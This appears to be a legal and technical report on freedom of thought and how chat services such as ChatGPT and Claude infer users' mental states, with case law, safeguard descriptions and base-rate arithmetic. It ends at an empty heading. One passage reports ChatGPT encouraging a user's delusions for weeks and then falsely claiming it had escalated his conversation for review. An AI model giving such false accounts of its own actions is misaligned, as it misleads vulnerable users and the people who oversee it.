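# Freedom of Thought and Chat Models That Infer Users' Mental States from Text

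## What the right to freedom of thought protects and why chat services raise it

Freedom of thought is a human right that protects what goes on inside a person's mind, such as beliefs, doubts, fantasies and intentions that the person has not acted on. International law places it beside freedom of conscience and freedom of religion and makes it absolute, so no public interest can justify a state in limiting it. For decades the right had little practical use, but AI chat services may change that. People type things into these services that they might tell nobody else, and the companies that run them use software to judge from the text whether a user is suicidal, losing touch with reality or moving towards violence. The service then changes its behaviour accordingly. The people who wrote the human rights treaties did not have in mind such mental-state inferences, which are conclusions that a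 machine draws from typed text about what a person feels, believes, intends or suffers from.

Three hypothetical users write to a chat model. A student working late on an essay writes that she wants to disappear. A man who is convinced that his television sends him messages asks for help working out what they mean. A teenager asks one admiring question after another about the manifesto of an attacker who killed several people.

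Before replying to the student, the service has to infer what she means by "disappear". She may want a week without email, or she may be thinking of killing herself, in which case it matters whether she has a plan and how soon she means to act. Depending on the answer, the right response could be help with the essay, a direct question about suicide, a helpline number or a call to somebody who can reach her. With the man, the service must judge whether he believes what he has written (he could be drafting a story, or complaining about advertisements that seem to follow him) and, if he does, whether the belief is a symptom of illness. With the teenager, it must judge attitude and then intention, because coursework, morbid curiosity, political sympathy and a plan to copy the attack can all lead to the same questions. The service could avoid guessing only by giving the same reply to everybody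 who used the same words, which would serve most of them poorly.

### The treaty texts

The right entered international law in 1948 with Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, under which everyone has the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The Declaration is not a treaty. The binding version is Article 18 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), or ICCPR, in force since 1976. The right includes the freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief and the freedom to manifest it in worship, observance, practice and teaching. Article 18 forbids coercion that would impair the freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief, and it allows states to set some limits only on the freedom to manifest one. Article 17 of the ICCPR protects privacy and correspondence against arbitrary or unlawful interference, and Article 19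 protects the holding of opinions and, separately, freedom of expression.

In Europe the equivalent is Article 9 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), usually known as the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces it, and the Court's registry keeps a guide to the case law. Article 10 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the corresponding right in EU law. According to the Charter's official explanations, included on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' page *Article 10*, this right has the same meaning and scope as Article 9 of the Convention. The explanations are not legally binding, but they are a recognised guide to interpretation, so Strasbourg judgments are also relevant when assessing a chat service under the Charter.

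### Inner and outer freedom

Lawyers call the inner sphere of thought, conscience, belief and opinion the *forum internum*, and the outer sphere of expression and manifestation the *forum externum*. The law protects the inner sphere without exception, but a state may limit the outer sphere by law where necessary for certain purposes.

No treaty article calls freedom of thought "absolute", but *The right to freedom of thought* (O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the argument that it is. Both the ICCPR and the European Convention grant a right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion, but the clauses that permit limits mention only the freedom to manifest one's religion or beliefs. Those clauses therefore cannot limit thought that nobody has manifested. O'Callaghan and colleagues add that the drafting records support this reading and that it is now dominant among scholars.

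The UN Human Rights Committee took the same view, with more authority, in *General comment No. 22* (1993). The Committee's eighteen experts monitor compliance with the ICCPR, and its general comments are the standard guide to interpreting the treaty. The Committee wrote that Article 18 covers thought "on all matters" and permits no "limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought and conscience, and that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts. The European Court of Human Rights similarly treats the right to hold a belief as absolute and unconditional, so a state may neither dictate what a person believes nor use coercion to change it.

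Privacy, unlike freedom of thought, is a qualified right. Article 8 of the European Convention lets a state interfere with private correspondence if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary for an aim such as protecting health or preventing crime. Suppose a government ordered every chat service to screen conversations for signs of suicide. Under Article 8, a court would weigh the lives the government hoped to save against the intrusion on people like the student. But if the screening interferes with her freedom of thought, the order is unlawful no matter how many lives it saves.

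This is a severe result, and it gives governments and judges a reason to define the right narrowly. A government that cannot argue that its interference was justified will argue that it did not interfere, and a judge who dislikes the consequences may be tempted to agree.

Classification also determines which grounds a government can use to restrict the teenager's questions. If they are ordinary expression, the government may invoke national security, which is a permitted ground under Article 19. The UN Human Rights Committee reads the limits on manifesting a belief strictly and points out that national security is not among the permitted grounds. If asking the questions manifests a belief, the government therefore has to rely on another ground, such as public safety. It has no ground for restricting them if they are thought.

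States may not suspend Article 18 of the ICCPR, even in an emergency. They may derogate from, or suspend, many of the treaty's other articles when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation. Article 4(2) lists the exceptions, which include Article 18 but not Articles 17 and 19. The European Convention has its own list, which omits Article 9, so that list does not itself prevent a European government from suspending freedom of thought during a war. But Article 15(1) of the Convention also requires emergency measures to be consistent with a state's other obligations under international law. For any state that has joined the ICCPR, those obligations include Article 4(2)'s ban on suspending Article 18.

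### Where the line blurs

The distinction between inner and outer freedom may be less clear than it looks. In a doctoral thesis based on all of the Article 9 case law, Roberts (2019) disputes the usual view that a clear, hierarchical divide separates an absolute inner sphere from a qualified outer one.

A more immediate difficulty is that the Strasbourg case law protects a conviction under Article 9 only if it reaches "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". The Court applied this test when it refused to protect Pastafarianism, the parody religion of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The teenager's political sympathies might meet the test if they amount to a worldview. The man's belief about his television may be the most important thing in his life, but it would be hard to call it cogent. The student's wish to disappear is not a conviction, so it would not qualify.

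The better reading of Article 9 seems to be that the entry test separates religions and worldviews from mere opinions and does not apply to thought itself. If the test applied to everything in the article, the provision would do little for two of the three people whose minds a chat service is most likely to assess. The Committee's phrase "on all matters" supports the better reading. So do two examples from Strasbourg cases collected in *Freedom of thought*, Ahmed Shaheed's 2021 report to the UN General Assembly. In those cases, "thoughts" could include an intention to vote for a particular party and the choice of a child's name, neither of which is a philosophy of life. Two examples are still weak evidence for this reading.

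Freedom of thought also overlaps with privacy. ODIHR's *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), discusses when mental privacy deserves absolute protection and when the qualified protection of privacy law is enough. It gives no single answer but lists criteria from the academic literature. These include how severely an interference affects the mind, how strong an interest the person has in keeping that sort of thought private, what method the interference uses, and how vulnerable the person is. Children and people with mental disabilities count as especially vulnerable. By the last criterion, the people a chat service has most reason to screen, such as a teenager or a man who may be psychotic, also have the strongest claim to absolute protection.

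### Why the right lay unused

The drafters of the Universal Declaration thought highly of the right. Shaheed quotes the French delegate René Cassin, who called it "the origin of all other rights", and the Lebanese delegate Charles Malik, who counted the mind among a person's "most sacred and inviolable possessions". Several delegates insisted that the right covered political, scientific and philosophical thought as well as religion, with the persecution of dissidents, scientists and free thinkers in mind. The drafters also rejected a Soviet amendment that would have made the right depend on national law and public morality (Yildirim-Vranckaert, 2024, *The Right to Construct Yourself and Your Identity*).

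The drafters did not define "thought". Some of the people Shaheed cites believe that the drafters left the word vague on purpose, so that its meaning could develop with science. ODIHR suggests that the protection seemed too obvious to need a definition. When a treaty's wording is unclear, lawyers may turn to the records of its drafting. Yildirim-Vranckaert did so for all three of the main human rights texts and concluded that the history does not supply sufficient answers to modern techniques for influencing minds.

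The missing definition matters for the student. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, whom Shaheed consulted, reserves "thought" for mental products with rich or substantive content and treats emotions and inclinations separately. On that view, a service that infers only that the student is miserable has not inferred a thought, whereas one that infers she is planning her death probably has. Others reply that emotions are part of thinking because they incline the mind one way or another. This seems right about despair in particular, because the feeling is hard to separate from the judgement that things will not improve.

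Courts have not filled the gap, because they have mostly decided such cases on other grounds. The UN Human Rights Committee twice found a violation of freedom of expression and then saw no need to consider freedom of thought. Shaheed counts one possible exception to this pattern. He finds that the European Court of Human Rights also tends to decide such cases on other grounds, and cites *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain*, a case about the forced "deprogramming" of alleged sect members, which the Court decided on the right to liberty. Little suggests that this is changing. The Court's *Article 9* (2026) page lists two cases from the summer of 2026, one about vegan meals for people in detention and in a psychiatric hospital and the other about the Jehovah's Witnesses' relations with the Italian state.

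O'Callaghan and colleagues offer two explanations for the neglect. The first is that other rights, chiefly privacy and expression, already protect most of what is at stake. This fits the cases well, since a judge who can find a violation of a familiar, qualified right has little reason to turn to an absolute right whose limits are undefined. The second is that people saw the right as symbolic. If thinking happens out of sight, it is hard to know when anyone has interfered with it.

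Chat services weaken the second explanation because they make it possible, in some cases, to show an interference. A user may write while still working out what they think, and the software infers their state of mind and the service acts on that inference within the same conversation. If the company keeps records, an investigator can find out what the software inferred, when, and what happened next. Whether the typed words count as thought is a separate and difficult question.

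Shaheed's report, written as the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, was the first full treatment of the right in the UN system. He drew on seven round tables and dozens of submissions, and proposed that the right has four attributes: freedom from having to reveal one's thoughts, freedom from punishment for them, freedom from their impermissible alteration, and an environment that enables free thought. The report is not legally binding, and Shaheed did not claim to have settled what thought is. He encouraged the UN human rights bodies to clarify the right further, including through a new general comment.

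ODIHR extended this work to generative AI, the technology behind chat services. Its chapter on the technology deals mainly with what such systems produce and who controls them, but several of its points apply equally to what a service infers. ODIHR notes that the complexity of generative AI can make it difficult or impossible to explain how a system reached a given output. It cites studies in which people trusted machines more readily than they trusted other people, which is a reason to doubt that a human reviewer will catch a mistaken flag. In discussing social media, it also warns that people's thoughts can be affected by knowing they are under surveillance. A student who expects software to assess her for suicide risk may stop writing about her feelings, and perhaps stop thinking them through.

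### The order of questions

A reviewer should first establish what the service actually concludes about a person, because every legal test depends on it. The absolute right comes before the qualified ones because no balancing against other interests can justify a breach of it. The EU's AI Act needs its own step because its rules on emotion recognition cover inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and may not cover typed words.

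1. What does the service infer about the user, and how often is it wrong?
2. Is the typed text thought, or the expression of thought?
3. If it is thought, does the service force the user to disclose it, punish the user for it or impermissibly alter it?
4. Who is acting: a state, a company, or a company that a law obliges to act?
5. Do the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition apply?
6. Do privacy and data protection law permit the inference and any record of it?
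7. Does the particular response, whether a helpline number, a changed answer or a referral to a parent or the police, pass each of these tests?

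## Establishing what a chat service infers and how often it is wrong

A single message to a chat service can pass through several systems, and each may produce its own inference about the person who typed it. One example is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which more than one billion people use each week, according to the company's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). When the student tells ChatGPT that she wants to disappear, the model that writes the replies has to interpret the remark. Separate software may check the message for signs of suicide risk, and a router may pass it to a different model. Another model may write a note about it for use in later conversations, and in serious cases a person may read the exchange. A legal reviewer has to assess each stage separately, since a service may keep no extra record at one stage and show the whole conversation to a stranger at another.

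### The model that writes the replies

The model works from the conversation so far, the operator's standing instructions and any stored notes the service adds. It produces a reply without a separate verdict on the user's state of mind, so a reviewer has to infer any such judgment from the reply's wording. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample exchange in which a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT answers that no aircraft can do this, suggests slow breathing, and adds that such feelings can be a sign of an overloaded brain. This reply treats the message as a probable delusion rather than, for example, the opening of a short story.

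OpenAI trains the model with detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and good and bad ways to respond. One covers severe mental health symptoms, mainly psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) and mania (abnormally high mood and energy), and includes weaker signals such as an isolated delusion. Another covers suicide and self-harm. A third covers emotional reliance, where a user seems attached to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Depression has no separate guide because OpenAI reasoned that its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute cases. The man with the television would probably come under severe symptoms. The teenager would come under none of the guides, since OpenAI deals with possible violence mainly through its rules on misuse.

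Anthropic also trains its chat model, Claude, by rewarding appropriate answers. It puts guidance on sensitive conversations into the instructions that Claude receives before every chat on the company's website.

This stage does not have to create any record beyond the conversation itself, which the user can see. Even in ChatGPT's temporary mode, OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

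A model's own account of what it has concluded about a user, and whom it has told, is not reliable evidence. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of Allan Brooks's ChatGPT transcripts, with his permission. ChatGPT had spent nearly a month encouraging Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he finally asked it to report the matter to OpenAI, it replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review and that his distress had automatically triggered a flag. Adler describes these as false promises. The operator's logs, by contrast, can show whether anything was flagged.

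### Separate classifiers

A classifier is a model that assigns a message or conversation to a category, such as "possible suicidal intent". It usually produces a score, and the operator chooses how high the score must be to count as a flag. Anthropic runs a small classifier over active conversations on Claude.ai. If it flags a conversation, the user sees a banner with a helpline and other sources of support. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the detection system is separate from Claude itself, and the banner does not reappear for about two hours after it is shown. The helplines receive nothing from the conversation. Anthropic does not state there whether it keeps a record of the flag, or for how long.

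The meaning of a flag depends on what the operator built the classifier to find. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm includes people who may be expressing suicidal thoughts, people who want advice on helping somebody else, and people working on fiction with significant themes of suicide. If a novelist writing such fiction sees the banner, the classifier is working as intended, but the flag doesn't establish whether the novelist is suicidal. If Anthropic stored the flag under a heading such as "suicide risk", the record would be unreliable as a description of the person, even though the flag was fairly accurate about the text.

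OpenAI uses a wider range of tools, listed in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026): classifiers, reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), blocklists and hash-matching (which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material). These tools analyse users' behaviour as well as their messages. OpenAI also runs classifiers on ChatGPT's replies and blocks those that break its safety rules. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it admitted that some replies had escaped the block, usually because the classifier rated the content as less severe than it was.

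Some restrictions need no inference about the user. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The teenager would meet that restriction even if OpenAI concluded nothing about the teenager's mind. Another rule in the same announcement does depend on an inference, because it requires ChatGPT to be more cautious with information open to misuse when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. Both rules could produce the same refusal, so a reviewer cannot tell from the refusal alone which one caused it.

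### Routing to another model

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would soon send some conversations to a reasoning model when its system detected signs of acute distress, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) explains that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in the company's tests. The router takes the conversation as input and outputs a choice of model, which in these cases depends on a conclusion about the user's emotional state.

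By the end of that month the trigger had broadened. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that the system may switch models when conversations touch on "sensitive and emotional topics". Turley added that the router decides message by message, each switch is temporary, and ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users received no notice of a switch. It also described a technical analysis by a user called Lex, who found that the router often redirected harmless emotional or personal messages, as well as questions about the model's own persona. This is evidence of overreach, but one user's tests cannot establish an error rate for the whole service.

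If the router switches models after the student's remark about disappearing, she may notice that the tone has changed without knowing why. Whether an unannounced switch could improperly alter her thinking is a separate legal question. To establish the facts, a reviewer would want to know whether OpenAI logs the switch and its trigger, which Turley's statement doesn't cover. The reasoning model may also produce intermediate text before it answers, and an inference that is only implied in the final reply could be explicit there.

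### Notes kept across conversations

Some warning signs make sense only in combination. A user might write about despair on Monday and ask an ordinary-looking question about medicines in a new chat on Thursday. To connect the two, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier safety-relevant context that ChatGPT can use in later replies. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model trained for safety reasoning writes these notes, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. ChatGPT is supposed to use them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and they are separate from the memory feature that personalises its replies.

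Safety summaries matter more legally than a router's momentary decision because they are stored and can affect how ChatGPT treats the same person on another day. OpenAI keeps them "only for a limited time" but does not say how long. Its announcement does not mention any way for users to read or correct a summary, and it does not identify which employees, if any, have access.

The summaries sometimes contain mistakes. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 out of 5 for factuality. Factuality matters more to the person described. OpenAI did not publish the distribution of scores, so the average could mean that nearly all summaries have small flaws or that most are perfect and a few are badly wrong. A summary can also be accurate but misleading. "The user asked how to disappear" would be an accurate note about the student, but it would make her next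 question about sleeping pills look alarming.

OpenAI found that the updates, which included new training as well as the summaries, improved ChatGPT's replies. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The company did not give the starting levels, so readers cannot work out how often the model still failed. The percentages also do not measure how often a summary wrongly described someone as at risk.

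### Human review

When OpenAI's automated tools flag an account or conversation for possible violence, trained staff read the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, even without an explicit target, method and date. The company says it wants human review because automated systems may pick up a signal without fully capturing "intent or nuance", which a reviewer would need to understand to judge the teenager.

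Staff also review some cases of possible self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate someone to alert in a crisis. When an automated system flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that an alert is possible, and a small team then decides whether to send one, aiming to do so in under an hour. The reviewers see the conversation, but the nominated person learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

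The number of reviewers affects how much they can correct. A subheading in Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. One woman who did the work, called Sarah in the article, felt she was reading people's diaries for a living. Her comparison matters for freedom of thought because people use diaries to work out what they think, and because at this stage another person is reading what they wrote.

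Other services may work quite differently, so before applying any of this to Google's Gemini, or to a companion app that simulates a friend or partner, a reviewer should ask the operator which of these stages it runs, what each one produces, and what it keeps.

### What OpenAI's weekly estimates measure

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group. Based on the 800 million weekly users at the time, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put the numbers at about 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of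 psychosis or mania. If the shares have stayed the same, a billion weekly users would include about 1.5 million and 700,000 people in those groups.

OpenAI also gave lower estimates by message, of 0.05% for suicide, 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.03% for emotional attachment. The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

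All these numbers are counts of signs in text, so they could include a screenwriter's draft and would leave out a suicidal person who asks ChatGPT only for recipes. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially as its methods improve. In a footnote, it explains that its system trades off precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, against recall, the share of unsafe conversations that it finds. OpenAI accepts some false positives to get useful recall.

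With a condition this rare, even a few false positives can distort the estimate. Let *p* be the true share of users who show the signs, *s* the share of them that the system flags, and *f* the share of everybody else that it flags by mistake. The share of all users that it flags is then

*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose the system flags 0.15% of users and catches 90% of the real cases. If it makes no false flags, the true share is about 0.17%. If it wrongly flags one in a thousand of the users who do not show the signs, the true share is only about 0.06%, and two-thirds of the flagged users are false positives. These error rates are invented for illustration. OpenAI did not publish the real ones or state whether it had corrected its estimates for them. The 0.15% is a reasonable guide to the scale of the problem, but it is too uncertain to prove that a particular kind of screening is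 necessary.

### Good replies and good detection

OpenAI published much more about how well ChatGPT replies than about how well it detects users' mental states, and the reply scores are not detection rates. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 model's replies complied with OpenAI's guides 91% of the time, up from 77%. The score rose from 27% to 92% on difficult conversations about other serious mental health problems, and from 50% to 97% on conversations about emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) identifies the versions compared as ChatGPT's default models of 15 August and 3 October 2025.

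The 91% is based on an automated grader's judgements of ChatGPT's replies, so it does not mean that ChatGPT recognises 91% of suicidal users. OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Since all the conversations in the test concerned suicide or self-harm, it could not show how often ChatGPT misreads somebody who is talking about something else.

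Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two people who each approved half the replies at random would still agree half the time. The clinicians could read the whole reply they were judging, so they seem unlikely to agree more often about the state of mind of a user they had never met.

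Anthropic's results should be read with the same care. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately between 98.6% and 99.3% of the time to single messages that involved clear risk. In longer conversations, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in only 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic also tested whether a model could recover when it took over a real conversation that had already gone wrong. Opus 4.5 succeeded 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%.

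Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research. This figure measures the model's refusals, so it can't be used as the missing false-flag rate for the classifier, which is a separate system. Claude could answer a question helpfully while the classifier displayed a crisis banner above the answer. Anthropic also wrote the test messages itself, which makes them a poor sample of what people really type.

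The research organisation Transluce ran a much larger independent test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 variants of AI models and 157 artificial users, many of them designed to be difficult cases. Over 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated judges scored. Recent models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They still helped with creative writing when the details suggested the story might be about the user's own suicide.

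That last result could come from failing to recognise the danger or from a poor decision after recognising it, and the two need different remedies. A model might also give the student a good answer without working out what she meant, because it responds gently to everybody. The Brooks case shows the opposite problem. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged the messages ChatGPT had sent to Brooks. This does not establish that anybody at OpenAI saw a flag at the time, but it suggests the company had tools that could detect the problem while ChatGPT went on encouraging him.

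### Evidence of missed cases and false alarms

The clearest recent evidence of missed cases concerns children. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, posed as children in crisis to test OpenAI's promise to notify parents. ChatGPT failed to notify them in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The 41% in the title is the share of replies that the group considered harmful, a separate measure from missed notifications. A month earlier, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) also reported failures in the alert system.

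A missing alert does not show which stage failed. The classifier may have missed the message, a reviewer may have dismissed the flag or not reached it in time, or the notification may not have been delivered. The result is the same for a parent, but the distinction matters to a reviewer because a more sensitive classifier would not help if a staff shortage caused the delay, and it would expose more teenagers' conversations to strangers.

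Common Sense Media (2026), which rates technology for families, found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled a crisis, and continued to do so when they tried to change the subject. This result is encouraging for clear signals, but it is little evidence of how Claude handles remarks like the student's, and it doesn't measure how often people who are well see the same resources.

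False alarms get less attention than missed cases, partly because showing someone an unnecessary banner does less harm. Anthropic says it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss somebody who could use it. This is a sensible policy for a message that the user can dismiss, but it would be a bad one for a system that called the police. An error rate that is acceptable for one response may therefore be unacceptable for another.

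### What a test of accuracy would need

An accuracy figure means little unless the tester says how the correct answers were determined. The tester could ask trained readers whether the text expresses suicidal intent, or have a clinician interview the person who wrote it. The tester could also wait to see whether the person attempts suicide or, in a case like the teenager's, violence. The same classifier could do well by the first standard and badly by the others. For example, several readers might agree that the student's message suggests suicidal thoughts, while a clinician might learn from a short interview that she meant she wanted a holiday.

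Simulated users solve part of the problem, because the researchers decide in advance what each one is suffering from. Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real people use their services to make its simulated users more realistic. A similar design could test detection as well as replies, but it would also need a very large number of simulated users with nothing wrong with them. As a rule of thumb, if a classifier raises no false flags in *n* ordinary conversations, the tester can be 95% confident that its true false-flag rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 ordinary conversations with no false flags, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

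Long conversations need a separate test. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew, and in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) it announced new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. The operator should also report results at the threshold it uses. The share of real cases a classifier catches and its rate of false flags both change with the threshold, so combining figures from different thresholds would misrepresent how the system performs.

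### The arithmetic of rare conditions

For anyone who has to justify acting on a flag, the most useful number is the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who really have the condition. It depends on the quality of the detector and also on how rare the condition is. With the same letters as before, it is

*s* × *p* ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

Suppose that 0.15% of one million users, or 1,500 people, are at risk of suicide. The percentage is OpenAI's figure for signs in text, used here as a stand-in for real risk. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It correctly flags 1,350 people and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 9,985 of the 998,500 people who are not at risk, so only about 12% of its flags are right.

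The table below adds a more precise detector and a much rarer danger, attackers who make up one in a million of 800 million users. The detector rates and the number of attackers are all assumptions.

| Population | Real cases | Share caught | False-flag rate | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million users, suicide risk | 1,500 | 90% | 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | about 12% |
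| 1 million users, suicide risk | 1,500 | 90% | 0.1% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | about 57% |
| 800 million users, planned attack | 800 | 90% | 0.01% | 720 | about 80,000 | about 0.9% |

The detector for attackers wrongly flags users at one hundredth the rate of the first detector for suicide risk, but more than 99% of its flags are still wrong. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about nine users in ten million. A detector that relies on a teenager's questions about a manifesto is unlikely to be nearly that accurate, because far more people study attacks than plan them.

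A fair objection to this arithmetic is that the detector does not flag people at random. Someone who has written a detailed plan to kill themselves is far more likely to be at risk than the average user, and most people never type anything that a sensible detector would flag. The false-flag rate over all users might therefore be well below 1%, and a flag based on an explicit plan would deserve much more confidence than the average flag.

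But the objection also implies that the errors fall on people who write about death or despair. Suppose that 20,000 of the million users do so in a given week, including all 1,500 people at risk. If the detector flags only people in this group, a false-flag rate of 0.1% over all users still means about 1,000 mistakes, all among the 18,500 who are not at risk. More than 5% of those 18,500 people, who include novelists, grieving relatives and the student who wants a holiday, are falsely flagged.

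Repeated screening increases a user's chance of being falsely flagged. At a false-flag rate of 0.01% per message, a person who sends 100 messages in a week would have about a 1% chance of at least one false flag, assuming that the errors are independent. They probably are not, since somebody who writes horror stories would attract repeated false flags while most users attracted none.

Human review can remove many false flags, but it also removes some true ones. Suppose reviewers confirm 80% of the true flags in the first row of the table and 5% of the false ones. About 1,080 true flags and 500 false ones would remain, so 68% would be right. But the two stages together would miss 420 of the 1,500 people at risk, compared with 150 for the detector alone. For the attackers, the same review would leave 576 true flags and about 4,000 false ones, so only about 13% would be right. These calculations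 also assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the detector's. Since both rely on the same text, convincing fiction may well fool both. People's readiness to trust machines, which ODIHR noted in its work on generative AI, also makes reviewers more likely to accept the detector's mistakes.

At ten minutes each, the roughly 80,700 flags for possible attackers would also take about 13,450 hours to review, or a 40-hour week for about 336 people.

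OpenAI's actual referrals are far fewer. Bot Mutiny reports that, by the company's own count, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no breakdown. The count suggests that OpenAI refers very few of its users, but it does not show how many of the people referred were dangerous or how many dangerous people the company missed. Later events would not fully settle this, since a person who never attacks anybody may have been harmless or may have stopped because the police arrived.

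### Differences between languages and groups

An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups of users. A classifier may be less reliable with ways of speaking that are rare in its training data. It might misread "I'm dead", which some English speakers use to mean that something is funny. A believer who writes that God spoke to her this morning may be describing ordinary prayer, but a classifier trained mostly on secular conversations might mistake it for a hallucination. A classifier can also miss a reference to suicide if the user's language has an indirect expression for it that didn't appear in the training data.

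OpenAI's network of clinicians has experience in 60 countries, and the helpline network behind Anthropic's banner covers more than 170. These figures are relevant to how well the services respond abroad, but they don't measure how accurately the services detect users' mental states there. In their descriptions of these safeguards, neither company breaks down its results by language, dialect or culture.

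The effect could be large. Suppose that speakers of one dialect are as likely as other users to be at risk, and that the detector catches 90% of those who are but wrongly flags 2% of the rest instead of 1%. These speakers would be wrongly flagged about twice as often as other users, and only about 6% of the flags against them would be right, compared with 12% in the first example. If most users wrote in standard English, the overall accuracy figure would barely change.

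## Deciding whether a prompt counts as thought or expression

After establishing what a service infers, a reviewer must decide whether the inference concerns thought, which is protected absolutely, or only expression, which is not. On the orthodox view, a prompt is always expression. Supporters of extended thought reply that some prompts are themselves thinking. A compromise treats the prompt as expression but the unstated beliefs and feelings behind it as thought.

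### The orthodox view

The orthodox argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Absolute protection covers only thoughts that a person has not manifested.
2. A person manifests a thought by choosing to put it into words for somebody or something else to receive.
3. A user who sends a prompt does this.
4. The prompt is therefore expression, and the rights that protect it, privacy and freedom of expression, are ones that a state may limit.

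O'Callaghan and colleagues accept premise 1 as law but question whether it is true as psychology. *The Right to Mental Privacy* (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, 2025) adds that Article 18 of the ICCPR and Article 9 of the European Convention protect the manifestation of religion and belief but not of thought, whose manifestation falls under freedom of expression instead.

Strasbourg case law supports the argument even where people had little choice about speaking. Ligthart and colleagues report that some states required people to reveal their religion by taking an oath in court, completing a wage-tax form or applying for an identity card. The European Court of Human Rights treated these as cases about the qualified freedom to manifest a religion. In *Wanner v. Germany*, it applied freedom of expression to a witness's duty to disclose what he knew about a crime. If answers a state demanded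 count as expression, a message the student chose to send would seem to count too. But none of these people was using the oath or the form to work out what they believed, and the extended-thought view depends on that difference.

If the student's message counts as expression, she would still have considerable, though qualified, protection. The right to privacy covers the message, and freedom of expression includes a right to remain silent, as the Court confirmed in *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* in 2024.

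### Writing that is itself thinking

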